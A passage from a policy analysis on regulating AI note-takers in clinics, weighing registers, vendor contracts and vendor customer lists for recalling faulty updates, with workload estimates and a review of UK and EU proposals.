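| Who detects the fault | Nobody, except by chance | The vendor, if the contract requires a suitable test | The vendor or the regulator, from pooled reports |
| Who can list the clinics | Anyone, but only clinics with an entry | The vendor, or the lead buyer under a shared contract | The vendor and the regulator |
| How fast clinics hear | The same day for listed clinics, once somebody has found the fault | They never get the update if the test works; otherwise when the vendor tells them | About 5 weeks after the update if clinics report everything they notice, 43 if they report a tenth |
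| If entries are missing | Unlisted clinics hear nothing | Clinics without the contract terms have no right to a warning | Unlisted customers depend on the vendor |
| If the vendor stays silent | The list still works | Each clinic knows only about its own errors | The regulator hears nothing unless clinics report to it directly |

### How much work is the filing?

If each of the 900 clinics used ten AI products, a complete register would need 9,000 entries. Vendors could provide the same information if each kept one customer list.

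The nearest official estimate of the work is for registration in the EU's database of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), registration should take a company no more than 2.5 hours on average, or €100 at €40 an hour. The time covers understanding the requirements, setting up the company's registration and entering details that the vendor already has. The Commission calculated the figure for a proposed law and did not time anyone doing the work.

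At 2.5 hours per entry, the clinics' register would take

9,000 × 2.5 = 22,500 hours,

at a cost of €900,000. Each clinic would spend 25 hours and €1,000. A clinic would need to set up its account only once, which would save some time, but its practice manager would also have to find out things that a vendor knows already.

If the 9,000 entries came from 60 vendors, and each vendor needed 25 hours to prepare its list (ten times the Commission's estimate), the total would be 1,500 hours and €60,000, one-fifteenth of the clinics' work. The difference would grow with each update. A vendor that released new software every month would change one file 12 times a year, while its 900 customers would have to make 10,800 changes in total to keep their entries current.

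But the vendors' lists would contain less information. A vendor can report that a clinic has four accounts but may not know whether the doctors use them for every consultation or only for letters. To find out, a regulator would still have to ask the clinic.

Incident reports would add work for the central desk. If each of the 60 vendors passed on one report a week, the desk would have 12 to read every working day. Most would concern isolated slips, and staff would need to compare them by product and release to find the few that were related.

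### Would a customer list expose trade secrets?

Vendors worry about disclosure partly because it could expose their methods. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that it wouldn't want to describe its methods on a public form because "that's our edge". A customer list wouldn't reveal those methods, because it contains no training data, prompts or code.

The list is still commercially valuable, because a competitor that obtained it could offer all 900 clinics a lower price the next day. This risk would be much smaller if only the regulator could read the list and the law exempted it from freedom of information requests.

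Attackers could also use the list. Someone who found a security flaw in the note-taker would know which 900 clinics to target, and the release numbers would show which of them had not installed the correction. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is already looking at how to balance the openness of its public algorithm records with security, including cyber threats.

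Restricting access reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because an attacker could break into the regulator's system and get every vendor's list at once. The regulator could limit the damage by collecting only an identifier for the institution, a contact address, the product and its release. It would not need patients' data or the doctors' passwords, and it could keep the contact addresses in a separate system.

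### Would the burden fall on small vendors?

The German AI Association (2026) argues that the AI Act has disproportionately burdened start-ups and smaller companies. Another industry group, EAIF, objects specifically to registering products that are exempt from the high-risk rules. Its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) lists this requirement among the provisions that it says add work without making anyone safer.

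Based on the Commission's figures, registration appears to be a minor part of the burden. The Commission estimated that ending registration for exempt products would save companies up to €148,500 a year across the EU, about 0.05% of the at least €297 million saved by all its proposed changes to the Act. The documentation and information duties for a single high-risk system cost around €8,000. A small vendor therefore has much more reason to object to the documentation than to a list it can export from its billing system.

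Incident reporting could cost a small vendor more, since an employee has to investigate each complaint. Exempting vendors based on their size would be risky, because a company with three employees can supply software to 900 clinics. It would make more sense to exempt vendors with few customers, since faults in their products can't spread as far.

### What about free accounts?

A vendor's list would leave out a doctor who uses a free account opened with a private email address. If 200 such doctors each produced 5,500 notes a year, the faulty update would omit 55 allergies from their notes each year, and no regulator could tell which clinics' records were missing them.

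The vendor can still reach the doctors through the product. Even without knowing where they work, it could show a warning to everyone who opens the affected release and require them to acknowledge it before drafting another note. But doctors who had stopped using the product would never see the warning, and the clinic's managers would hear about it only if a doctor admitted to using an account that the clinic may not have allowed.

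Vendors could ask new users where they work and report the answers. Some users would leave the question blank or make something up, so the regulator should treat the result as a rough count. Most note-taker users in *Ambient AI in primary care* had the same product, so one vendor's records could cover much of a market, but only if the vendor could link its accounts to practices.

### A public list or a private one?

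A list that only the regulator can read is enough for a recall. The regulator can find the clinics, warn them and ask the vendor about the fault without revealing the vendor's customers to its competitors. But nobody outside the regulator can check the list. A vendor could leave out 50 clinics by mistake, and those clinics wouldn't know they were missing. The regulator could reduce this problem by letting each institution see and correct its own entries.

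A public list would also let patients, journalists and researchers find mistakes and see whether the regulator acted. Public bodies have a stronger duty to accept this scrutiny than a private firm with five employees does. The list could reasonably name the state schools and councils that use a product and give only a total for private customers.

Safety information can be public even when the customer list isn't. In September 2026, a commission set up by the MHRA recommended that people be able to search for an AI medical device's safety record, including any adverse incidents. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the agency's existing interactive profiles for drugs. If note-takers were included, a clinic could look one up before buying it, and a patient who knew which product the clinic used could look it up too.

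### Proposals that combine the remedies

The same commission has proposed the fullest combination of remedies for health care. Besides the searchable safety information, it recommends continuous monitoring of AI devices in use and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. New AI models would go to a limited number of places under close supervision before getting fuller authorisation.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that contracts would set out the risk controls the manufacturer and the health care provider must each maintain, so that frontline staff are not left "carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Manufacturers would report regularly on performance and could face fines for breaking the law. The commission also wants a better Yellow Card scheme. These measures could improve testing and reporting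 in the allergy example, but neither the MHRA's announcement nor HTN's account mentions a customer list.

The recommendations also focus on medical devices, which excludes the note-taker in the example. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians took the agency's July guidance to mean that this would not change. Six weeks later the commission recommended updating the definition of a medical device to clarify which software it covers. The government has not yet published its response, so it is unclear whether vendors of ordinary note-takers will have to report anything.

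Others have called for national oversight of note-takers in particular. Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026) describes a public dialogue whose participants wanted checks on accuracy, data security and staff training, and the right to opt out. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has opened an investigation into note-takers in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). HSSIB supports the commission's view that developers, health care providers and regulators share responsibility for safety.

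Proposals from outside health care tend to combine sources of information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system in which both developers and users report incidents. It cites aviation, where some schemes encourage reporting by giving people limited immunity from enforcement. Such immunity could matter for the clinics, because a doctor who reports a missing allergy also admits to approving the note. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that monitoring by vendors and deployers needs support from users, outside auditors and central bodies that track incidents.

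Royall reports that local government members of the GovAI Coalition have begun to pool vendors' answers and look for products they could buy together. If they also pooled the audits and trials that Kuehnert and colleagues recommend, they would know more about a product than any single council, and buying it together would give them a shared contract through which to demand corrections.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for inspectors to collect product lists during their visits, although the Care Quality Commission can already ask practices about their note-takers. Visits would be too slow to build the main list. If inspectors saw each of the 900 clinics once every five years, after 12 months they would have asked only 180 of them about the faulty release.

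Those 180 visits would be enough to check a list that vendors had already supplied. An inspector could ask the staff which AI products they used, including free accounts, and compare their answers with the list. If 18 of the 180 clinics used a product that was missing from the list, and the clinics were a fair sample, the regulator could estimate that about 10% of all clinics did, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 15%. The true figure would probably be higher, because some staff would not mention their own accounts.
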